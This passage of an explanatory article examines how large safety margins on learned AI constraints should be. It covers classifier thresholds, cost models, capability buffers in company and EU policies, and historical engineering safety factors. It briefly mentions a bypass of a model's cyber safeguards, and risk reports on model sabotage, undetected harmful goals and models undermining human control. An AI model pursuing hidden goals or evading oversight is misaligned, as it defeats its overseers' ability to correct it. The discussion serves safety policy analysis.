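# How Large Should Safety Margins on Learned AI Constraints Be?

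## What is a safety margin on a learned constraint?

A safety margin is the distance between the point at which a system or its operator acts and the point at which unacceptable harm begins. Engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect, because they may have misjudged the traffic or the steel. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) leave similar margins when they limit what their systems may say, do or become able to do. Many of these limits rely on a model, trained on data, to estimate how harmful an output is or how capable a system has become. These estimates are sometimes wrong, so developers act before the estimate reaches the dangerous level, though how far below that level they should act is unsettled.

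A constraint is a limit on a system's behaviour or use. Some constraints can be checked directly; a program can count the messages a user has sent today and stop at a hundred. A *learned constraint* needs a *predictor*, a trained model or set of tests that uses something observable, such as the text of an answer, to estimate something nobody can observe directly, such as the harm the answer would do. The *true limit* is the level of real harm or capability that the system must not pass. The *operating limit* is the predicted value at which the system or its developer acts, for example by blocking the answer. The *safety margin* is the distance between the operating limit and the true limit.

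Robotics researchers use the same concepts under other names. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) start from a "failure set", the states a machine must never enter, and have the machine learn from trial runs which actions to rule out. They point out that it must rule out some actions before failure occurs, since a craft can still be in the air when a crash has become unavoidable. The estimated boundary comes from a finite number of samples, and researchers commonly draw it well inside the region that seems safe.

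A developer can state a margin as a difference or as a ratio. If harm becomes unacceptable at 0.5 and the system acts at 0.35, the difference is 0.15 and the ratio is 0.5 / 0.35, or about 1.43. Engineers traditionally use a ratio, the safety factor, which is strength divided by expected load. Ratios make sense for quantities with a natural zero, like weight. Many learned scores have no natural zero. Some predictors put zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the limit is zero and a ratio to it is useless.

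Differences also have a problem, because their meaning depends on the scale. A classifier typically computes a raw score z and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The steps from 0.35 to 0.5 and from 0.05 to 0.20 are both 0.15 wide on the 0-to-1 scale, but the first covers about 0.62 units of raw score and the second about 1.56. A margin of 0.15 therefore means little unless one knows where on the scale it lies.

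"Margin" can also mean either the buffer a designer requires in advance or the one a system has at a given moment, and the two are easy to confuse. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "constraint margin" for the second, defined as the system's current expected score on a safety measure minus the required minimum. In its experiments, one training method kept this margin above zero throughout, while a standard method repeatedly let it fall below zero before reaching its final result.

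### A worked example

Suppose a trained model predicts the harm of each chatbot output on a scale from 0 to 1. True harm above 0.5 is unacceptable, and the system blocks every output with a predicted harm of 0.35 or more. The true limit is 0.5, the operating limit is 0.35, and the safety margin is the difference, 0.15.

The underestimate, e, is true harm minus predicted harm. An output with true harm h gets through only if its predicted harm, h − e, is below 0.35, so e must exceed h − 0.35. An unacceptable output has h above 0.5, so it gets through only if e exceeds 0.15. The margin therefore guarantees only that an underestimate of 0.15 or less cannot let an unacceptable output through.

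| True harm | Predicted harm | Underestimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | The system blocks it. With an operating limit of 0.5 it would have passed. |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | An unacceptable output passes. |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | A very harmful output passes. |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | The system blocks an acceptable output. |

The output with true harm of 0.90 is the kind to worry about. It might be a dangerous recipe in a cipher that the scoring model cannot decode. To catch it with a margin alone, the developer would have to block at 0.05, and the chatbot would then answer almost nothing. The last row shows what the developer loses by using a margin even when the predictor makes no mistake.

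The margin also doesn't help if the developer has put the true limit in the wrong place. If harm becomes unacceptable at 0.3, a system that blocks at 0.35 acts too late. Even when the limit is right, the system may correctly pass ten outputs, each with a true harm of 0.3, that add up to something much worse when one user collects them.

How often unacceptable outputs get through depends on the *failure distribution*: the probabilities of the sizes of error (or, for a bridge, of load) that could carry a system past its true limit. For example, three scoring models might be used with the same operating limit of 0.35 on outputs whose true harm is barely above 0.5. If the first model's errors follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the margin is three standard deviations wide and about 1 in 740 of these outputs passes. If the second model's errors follow a similar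 curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 1 in 6 passes. The third model is nearly perfect on 99% of these outputs but scores the remaining 1% as harmless, so 1 in 100 passes. Doubling the margin to 0.30 cuts the second model's rate from 16% to about 2% but doesn't change the third's.

The numbers in the example are close to those in real guardrails, the filters that developers put around language models. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a simple filter that blocks a prompt at a harm score of 0.50, and a tiered version that passes prompts below 0.30 and blocks those at 0.90 or above. For scores in between, the language model writes an answer and the filter scores that too, so an uncertain score leads to a second check instead of a refusal. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), on a filter for prompts in Bangla, uses a threshold of 0.43 in its experiments and reserves 0.35 for deployments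 that need to catch more unsafe prompts. The default threshold in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) is 0.25.

The example puts predicted and true harm on one scale to make the arithmetic easy to see, but real filters work differently. The scores in *BanglaVeilGuard* and *Reflex-Guard* are estimated probabilities that a prompt is unsafe, while the true label is either yes or no. There is no true limit on the same scale as the threshold, so strictly speaking there is no distance to measure. Lowering the threshold still has the effect of a margin, because the filter catches more harmful prompts and blocks more harmless ones.

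Developers arrive at thresholds like these by *calibration*, which means using data to set a threshold or factor so that the system meets a stated failure rate. It matters whether that failure is a false alarm or a miss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of their classifiers so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. That fixes the rate of false alarms but does not control the rate of misses, so the team had to look for misses separately by asking people to attack the system. For a first-stage classifier that uses little compute, they instead set the threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of all traffic then went on to a check that uses more compute.

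### Where these margins occur

Margins on learned constraints appear in training, in deployment, and in decisions about how capable a model may become before its developer adds safeguards.

In training, the predictor is usually a *cost model*, a trained model that scores how harmful an answer is. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores. Dai and colleagues split the feedback into helpfulness and harm, and trained a separate model on each, with the cost model scoring harm. Crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. These labels let the cost model learn a scale on which zero marks the boundary between safe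 and unsafe. Training then maximised helpfulness while holding the average cost at or below a threshold. Dai and colleagues set that threshold to 0 in the first of three rounds and to −3 in the other two, which amounts to a margin of 3.

Under the cost model, an answer with a cost of −3 has about a 95% chance of being less harmful than an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary. But the limit applies to the average cost, and nine answers at −4 and one at +6 also average −3, even though the answer at +6 is far into unsafe territory. Dai and colleagues first aimed to keep every answer at or below zero, but they switched to the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter version.

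In deployment, the safety margin is set by a classifier's threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect dangerous biology requests to the company's model Claude Fable 5 and hand them over to a less capable model. The classifiers also catch a band of requests that are very likely benign, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. At launch this band was so wide that the system blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that define blocked content, retrained the classifier, and found in its own tests that biology-related handovers fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier separates benign from dual-use requests more finely, so the boundary could move closer to the content it is meant to stop. The announcement gives no figure for harmful requests that get through, so readers cannot weigh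 the drop in handovers against any loss of protection.

A margin in deployment also means that an attacker who gets past the operating limit may still be short of real harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the bypass as minor, reaching only routine defensive work, and cites tests in which several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge a breach, though it relies on the developer's view of where the true limit lies.

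The remaining kind of margin concerns a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer adds protections. Developers estimate how close a model is to that level by testing it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls such levels Critical Capability Levels and sets "alert thresholds" below them. Each alert threshold should be low enough that a model does not reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls this distance a safety buffer. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page that quotes Google's own document, Gemini 3.1 Pro is inside the buffer for cyberattacks, having reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Reaching an alert threshold does not always lead to tighter safeguards. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response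 may include moving the alert threshold.

Developers have often stated this kind of margin as a ratio of *effective compute*, a measure of capability growth that counts better algorithms as additional training compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded by the 2026 version, defines it by performance. Effective compute has grown by a factor of K when a model improves on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have if trained with K times the compute. A fourfold increase can come from four times the hardware, better methods on the same hardware, or a mixture. Google DeepMind roughly equated a sixfold increase with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

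Capability tests have their own source of error, the *elicitation gap*, which is the difference between the ability a test measures and what the model can do with more skilled or better-funded effort. Attackers may fine-tune a stolen model, connect it to software tools, or write better prompts than the testers did. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 50 on some scale of ability and the developer sets an alert at 45. If the developer's tests measure 40 but a determined group can get 55 out of the same model, the model is already past the limit without triggering the alert, because the margin of 5 is smaller than the elicitation gap of 15. Google's framework acknowledges that other actors may put in significantly more effort than its own testers, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative.

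### Why the size is hard to set

Choosing these margins well is hard for three reasons. The first is that developers seldom know the real distribution of failures, which the worked example had to assume in order to calculate the miss rate. They can measure a classifier's errors on labelled examples, but nobody labels most of the outputs that pass unnoticed in deployment. There is also very little data on the most serious harms. When Google DeepMind assessed whether Gemini 3 Pro could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, it called its harm estimates "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data.

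Another difficulty is that the predictor is itself learned, and its errors are not fixed like variation in the strength of steel. Training pushes a model towards outputs with low predicted cost, including outputs whose cost the predictor underestimates, and attackers deliberately look for the same errors. Where the errors lie can therefore matter more than how many there are. In a simulation of a hovering craft by Massiani and colleagues, the learned constraint wrongly excluded 43% of the safe actions, yet the craft's behaviour differed from the best safe behaviour by only 2% on average, because the constraint was accurate in the region where the controller steered the craft. An error of the same size in that region would have caused a crash. The craft entered the failure set four times during learning.

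Statistical checks do not remove the problem if they rely on the same predictor. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, accept a trained chatbot only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed on held-out prompts, stays within the limit. These costs come from the same cost model used to train the chatbot, so the bound accounts for sampling error in the prompts but not for errors in the cost model.

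The last difficulty is that capability grows between calibrations. After testing a model, an AI developer goes on training it or releases a successor, and even an unchanged model can do more once people find better prompts and tools for it. A classifier threshold that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for a more dangerous model this year. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers on a later model, Fable 5.1, citing the model's increased cyber capabilities. The classifiers had also improved enough that, even with the wider margin, they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

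## What do rules and company policies now say about the size of margins?

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, requires the AI developers that sign it to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. It does not specify a size, and neither do the policies that Google and Anthropic published in 2026, so each developer decides how large the margin should be.

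### A margin without a size

The code accompanies the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Broadly, this means the potential for large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof.

Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, such as help with biological weapons, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one above anything the model has reached. The developer then judges the model against these tiers, allowing for a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the developer must deal with it before going further by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model.

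The margin must be appropriate for the risk, and it must take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the source of the risk, for example a model that becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example tests that draw out less than the model can do, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments;
- the safeguards, which somebody may circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

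Two developers could allow for all of these and still arrive at quite different margins. Suppose a tier begins at 100 on some scale of ability, and both developers think their tests may miss 10 points and the model may gain 15 more before the next assessment. A developer that adds the two allowances has to act at 75. One that treats them as independent errors that seldom reach their worst values together may take the square root of 10² + 15², which is about 18, and act at 82. The code doesn't specify which method to use. Neither margin covers the failure of safeguards, which can't be measured in points on this scale because it lets more people use the model's existing abilities without making the model more capable.

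The code also lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The smallest possible margin on such a scale is one step, and nobody can say how wide a step is.

Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, details the safety margins, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The office can then object to a thin margin, but the code gives no figure to compare it with. A reviewer who had read several companies' reports could at least tell which company leaves the smallest margins.

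Developers must also estimate when they will first have a model above the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts affect the margin because a company that expects to reach the next tier in four months, but plans its next full assessment in six, must either act now or test sooner.

### Sizing a margin from past errors

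Developers could use one item on the code's list, the accuracy of similar past assessments, to calculate the size of the margin. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, outlines a method in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer. This version is based on the third draft of the code.

The sample policy separates quantitative from qualitative margins. If a developer can calibrate its tests with little uncertainty, it states the margin as a ratio or percentage, bases the size on the accuracy of earlier evaluations, and adjusts it in proportion to the severity of the risk. Otherwise, it relies on expert judgement and cautious milestones, and scales its effort to draw out the model's abilities to what real adversaries might do.

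METR gives no figures for the margin, but the cyberattack tier in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a revision that follows the final code, can illustrate how one would work. A model reaches that tier when it solves, half the time, security challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. If a developer retested ten older models with better prompts and tools and found that the worst of its original estimates was too low by a factor of 1.6, it would treat a new model as having reached the tier at a measured five hours, since 5 × 1.6 = 8. It would use a larger factor for a more severe risk, though METR does not say how much larger.

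A record like this probably understates the errors, because the retest is also an estimate. If both tests miss the same ability, the record shows no error. The record also covers only testing, so the developer still needs separate allowances for models that improve later and for safeguards that fail.

Changing where a tier begins can matter more than the size of the margin. In August 2025, METR's sample tier for AI research began at machine learning projects that take experts eight hours. In November, METR raised that limit to 40 hours and required stronger security against theft of the model. This fivefold increase is much larger than a margin of 1.6.

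METR wrote the samples to illustrate what the rules call for and does not recommend them as sufficient. In the November version, METR says it does not believe the framework is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### What companies do in place of a number

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google ties the safety buffer below each critical level to the time between full assessments. If progress speeds up and the buffer no longer looks adequate, Google may adjust the threshold or test more often. A company that tests twice as often has to allow for roughly half as much growth between tests, so more testing can substitute for a wider buffer. The framework does not include the growth rate Google assumes or the resulting size of the buffer.

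Google also has a reason to be less conservative about the risks of AI research. It usually assumes that outsiders may work harder than its own testers, but it drops that assumption here because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence of what its models contribute. That seems reasonable as long as no rival learns to get much more out of a similar model.

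The April version introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical levels and cover significant but not severe harm. A tracked level is a second limit for a lesser harm, not a margin that allows for errors in measuring the critical level. If Google's tests underestimate a model's capabilities, they may miss both levels.

One tracked level, which covers stealth and the model's awareness of its own situation, does have a margin built into its wording. A model reaches that level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. A developer that must act unless it can rule out a danger will act earlier when its tests are poor. The margin therefore widens with uncertainty without anyone choosing a number, though someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule the danger out.

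In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

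Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original approach, in which the company set capability levels in advance, matched each with required safeguards, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers instead make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it publishes its own reasoning in risk reports every three to six months.

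Anthropic's new policy gives a number for the threshold, not for a safety margin. Anthropic will consider AI research dramatically accelerated if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, so two years of progress in one year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

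The threshold also counts as met if Anthropic expects this doubling, so the company can act before it happens. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a November 2026 share prospectus that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and the gap between them works as a margin whose size depends on how far ahead the company looks and how good its forecasts are.

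An early warning helps only if the developer recognises it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

In the risk reports, an argument takes the place of a measured distance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that models have undetected, harmful goals across most situations, and "somewhat likely" that the resulting harm would be mitigated. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of such goals without effective mitigation is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. With 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%. Both readings fit the report's wording, but the results differ by a factor of ten.

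| Document | Figure for a dangerous level | Figure for the margin | How the developer settles the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | None; developers define measurable tiers | None | By allowing for three kinds of uncertainty and justifying the result to the AI Office |
| METR's first sample policy | For AI research, about double the rate of growth in effective compute | None; a ratio or percentage where tests allow | From the accuracy of past evaluations and the severity of the risk |
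| Google, version 3.1 | None; descriptions in words | None | From expected growth before the next assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | For AI research, double the normal rate of progress | None | Through a written argument that the risk is contained |

California's SB 53, a law on transparency in advanced AI, requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers may use several tiers of thresholds. The clause, which METR quotes, does not mention a margin below them. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so its scaling policy doesn't show how it meets the law.

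### The dispute over fixed numbers

Anthropic's technical reason for abandoning preset levels is that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Its 2023 policy included a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute, but a year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain around that buffer. Its techniques could not produce "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the resulting danger minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Google likewise writes that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

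These are good reasons to distrust a precise number, but weaker reasons to publish none, because a developer that knows little about its errors needs a larger margin. A rough public figure would also let outsiders check whether the developer kept to it, although a sixfold buffer that nobody can measure looks more protective than it is.

Anthropic's other reason is competition. Its earlier policy aimed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises that if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The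 promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Google also takes rivals into account. It considers its own release likely to add little risk if a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public.

A margin set this way depends partly on what competitors do, which is not among the uncertainties in Measure 4.1. The companies may be right that one developer's caution achieves less when others aren't cautious, but a company could still publish the margin it would want if everyone cooperated. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would be the natural place for such a figure, but Anthropic also calls for strong arguments there instead.

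Critics doubt that the arguments are strong enough. Anthropic concluded in February that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's reviewers judged in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic essentially concedes an objection at several points in its August report and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

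If that complaint is fair, it is serious, because a margin is meant to make such doubts change what a developer does. If a developer uses a numerical margin and concedes that its tests may miss something, it has to start acting at a lower score. If it relies on a written argument instead, it can list the same doubt as a limitation and reach the conclusion it would have reached anyway.

Developers find it harder to allow for uncertainties that nobody has identified. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the security aspects of that report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had overlooked for eleven months. A generous margin on model capability would not have closed that gap, but the allowance for failing safeguards that the code requires might have made the company less dependent on the classifiers.

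Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, it commits to an outside review when a risk report covers a model past its AI research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

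At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A pause gives safeguards time to improve while the publicly available models stay the same, and this helps even if nobody has measured a margin. It does less to reduce the risk from automated research, which arises from models that a company uses internally.

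## How did engineers set safety factors without failure statistics?

Anthropic gave up preset capability levels partly because it could not measure how close its models were to them. Victorian engineers set numerical limits even though they had almost no figures on how often bridges failed. They found the stress (force per unit of area) that would break a piece of iron, divided it by a safety factor of about 4 to 6, and allowed no higher stress in the finished structure. They chose the factor by judgement, based on what had stood up so far, and later engineers lowered it as more structures stayed up. This worked well as long as new structures behaved like the old ones.

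### Iron bridges

In May 1847 a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester collapsed under a passenger train, killing five people. Its girders were cast iron, which is brittle and weak in tension. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the railway commissioners thought engineers knew enough about cast iron under steady pressure but too little about what happened when heavy weights crossed it at speed. The government appointed a royal commission, which published an extensive report in 1849, according to the National Railway Museum.

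The commission reportedly arrived at a safety factor by asking designers for their opinions. According to a lecture excerpted in *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, one designer suggested three, another suggested seven, and the commission settled on six. The lecture is a loose account given long afterwards, but one would expect such a spread from experts with no failure statistics. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, one of the most eminent engineers of the time, opposed the exercise. He told the commission that rules would turn the errors of the day into law, and that an incompetent engineer could follow all of them and still blunder.

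Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the earliest recorded use of the term "safety factor" to an 1858 manual by the Scottish engineer William Rankine. He also notes that the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

Britain's Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, limited the stress on any part of a wrought-iron bridge to 5 tons per square inch under the bridge's own weight plus the heaviest possible load. Wrought iron broke at about 20 tons, so the safety factor was 4. Chest of Books' *Working Stresses*, a page from an old building manual, shows how engineers adjusted such figures. Good bar iron broke at nearly 28 tons, so a factor of 4 gave a limit of about 7. The manual reduces this to 6 because wind causes sudden shocks, and to 5 if the builder doesn't know the quality of the iron. For cast iron, it recommends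 a 30% allowance for air holes and other defects.

Part of Brunel's complaint proved true of steel, which builders could not use widely because the Board of Trade had no limit for it. Chest of Books' *Bearing Strength* describes how a committee of engineers set one. The committee had test results for steel samples, but builders had too little experience with steel structures for it to draw conclusions from. It therefore borrowed the ratio of 4 from iron, assumed that steel broke at 26 tons, and set the limit at 6½ tons. Ordinary steel actually broke at 29 to 35 tons, so the real factor was between about 4.5 and 5.4. Somebody checking only the official ratio would miss the extra margin created by the low estimate of strength.

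Other designers had more freedom. Project Runeberg's *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* gives safety factors from 4 to 40 and leaves the choice to the designer's "experience and good judgment". A factor of 4 may be enough for a temporary structure whose greatest load is known. *Building Laws And Specifications Continued*, from the Cyclopedia Of Architecture, Carpentry And Building, explains why the factor depends on the material. Timber has knots and hidden rot, so a piece of timber is more likely than a piece of steel to be much weaker than average. Materials also change with age, and owners use buildings in ways the designer never intended.

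### What one number had to cover

Hansson lists five things that engineers expect a safety factor to compensate for: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can, at least in principle, measure variation in loads and materials and describe it with probabilities. They can't do the same for a mistake in their theory. As Hansson points out, it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

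Even the measurable part is hard to estimate, because failures happen at the extremes, where engineers have the least data. Suppose tests on a material give an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Two common probability curves, the gamma and the lognormal, both fit these figures, and under both, about 15% of pieces have a strength below 80. But about 1 piece in 21,000 falls below 40 under the gamma curve, compared with about 1 in 340,000 under the lognormal. An engineer would have to break tens of thousands of samples to find out which is right. Hansson considers this a major reason engineers kept using safety factors even for failures they would have preferred to treat with probabilities.

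Philosophers of engineering call this the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, use this distinction to make sense of 24 principles from the safety literature, which they sort into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves (which include safety factors), designs that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compare safety factors with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each failure is, and conclude that engineers need both. Probabilities are particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to rely on them alone.

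Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who claims to have designed an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, the chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis might be wrong.

That is a good argument for having some protection that doesn't depend on the analysis, but a weaker one for any particular safety factor. It gives no reason to prefer a factor of 4 to a factor of 2. Extra strength also helps only if the structure would otherwise fail from lack of strength, whereas lifeboats help whatever sinks the ship.

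Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, defend safety factors more modestly, as rules of thumb. They compare them to the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front. Three seconds gives slow drivers enough time to react, which two would not, and a fourth would add little. Drivers can also count to three without taking their eyes off the road. Nobody arrived at the number by calculating the best balance between speed and safety. On this view, a safety factor is a practical way to reach a decision that is safe enough, and engineers can revise it when they learn more.

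### The aircraft factor of 1.5

Aircraft designers still use a safety factor that began as an opinion. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) reconstructed its history for the US Air Force, mainly from the accounts of two engineers, Epstein of the Army Air Corps and Shanley of the civil aviation authority.

Wilbur Wright wrote to his father in 1900 that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s designers were using a "load factor", the load on the aircraft in flight as a multiple of its weight. Each type of aircraft had to withstand a certain load factor without breaking, and engineers assumed that pilots would normally reach only about half of it, which implied a safety factor of 2.

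Flight tests soon undermined that assumption. No rule required pilots to stay below half the breaking load, and in 1924 James Doolittle reached a load factor of 7.8 in a fighter designed for 8.5, which left a safety factor of only 1.09. The Air Corps raised the required load factor for fighters to 12, but by 1930 a pilot had reached 9, which left a safety factor of 1.33.

The aircraft survived, and engineers gradually changed their minds about how much margin they needed. In the 1930 tests, for example, the loads measured on one fighter's tail were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed a safety factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and cited the same measurements as support for it. Muller and Schmid note that neither value had a statistical basis.

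The Air Corps introduced a factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in March 1934. Shanley liked it because it did not penalize existing aircraft, which were already flying at up to two-thirds of their breaking load. The Air Corps also preferred a single number to the Navy's factors, which ranged from 1.35 to 2 depending on the manoeuvre and the part.

At about the same time, engineers began charting the speeds and accelerations allowed for each aircraft. This may have mattered more than the choice of 1.5. The margin had been a guess about what pilots usually did, but it now became the gap between a stated operating limit and the load at which the aircraft would break. Engineers could check whether flights stayed within that limit by recording speed and acceleration.

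The engineers also considered weight. Designing for the most violent manoeuvre on record would have meant raising the breaking load factor to 15.75, and they decided that this would make the aircraft too heavy.

In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre, considered lowering the safety factor of 1.5. He thought this was the ratio between the stress that breaks aluminium and the stress that permanently bends it, and newer alloys could be loaded closer to their breaking point without permanently bending. He left the factor unchanged after his colleagues told him it had nothing to do with that ratio. They said it allowed for metal fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in thickness, and might also help an aircraft hit by shellfire.

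American law still requires a safety factor of 1.5 for airliners, but engineers no longer agree on what it is for. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, say that it covers unexpectedly high loads, the bending they cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They insist that it does not cover weak materials, poor design, manufacturing mistakes or errors in the analysis, although covering analysis errors was one of the reasons for keeping the factor in 1939. Their warning makes sense, because several teams could each rely on the same spare 50% to cover a different problem. An inspector can easily confirm that a wing has a factor of 1.5, but will find it harder to tell whether those problems have already used up the margin.

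Engineers also keep the factor because lowering it would save little weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate that a factor of 1.4 would make an aircraft's structure about 4% lighter, and 1.25 about 10.5% lighter. They prefer to save weight through tighter manufacturing and better load estimates.

Spacecraft engineers used a lower factor, 1.4. An Air Force laboratory chose it for the booster of the X-20, a planned spaceplane, on condition that the structure also had a factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA kept the 1.4 but accepted 1.0 against permanent bending. It reduced the chance of excessive loads by measures such as updating the flight software on launch day and restricting how spacecraft re-entered the atmosphere. In the 1990s engineers from NASA's crewed and robotic programmes agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures. The latest edition of the standard they wrote, *Structural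 Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), made only administrative and editorial changes.

Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers let the Air Force use a safety factor of 2 instead of new tests when it modified payloads that had already passed strength tests. Others then began using a factor of 2 to justify skipping tests in general, even for structures that had never been tested. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable because a high factor can't make up for a mistake about how loads pass through the structure.

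### The factor of 100 for chemicals

Toxicologists face a similar problem, because they cannot ethically poison people to find out how much of a chemical is dangerous. In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed estimating a safe dose for people by taking a dose that does not harm animals and dividing it by 100.

Toxicologists now usually treat the 100 as two factors of 10. One allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people, such as pregnant women, being more sensitive than the average person. If 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day has no harmful effect on mice, dividing by 10 gives 5 for a typical person, and dividing by 10 again gives 0.5 for a sensitive one.

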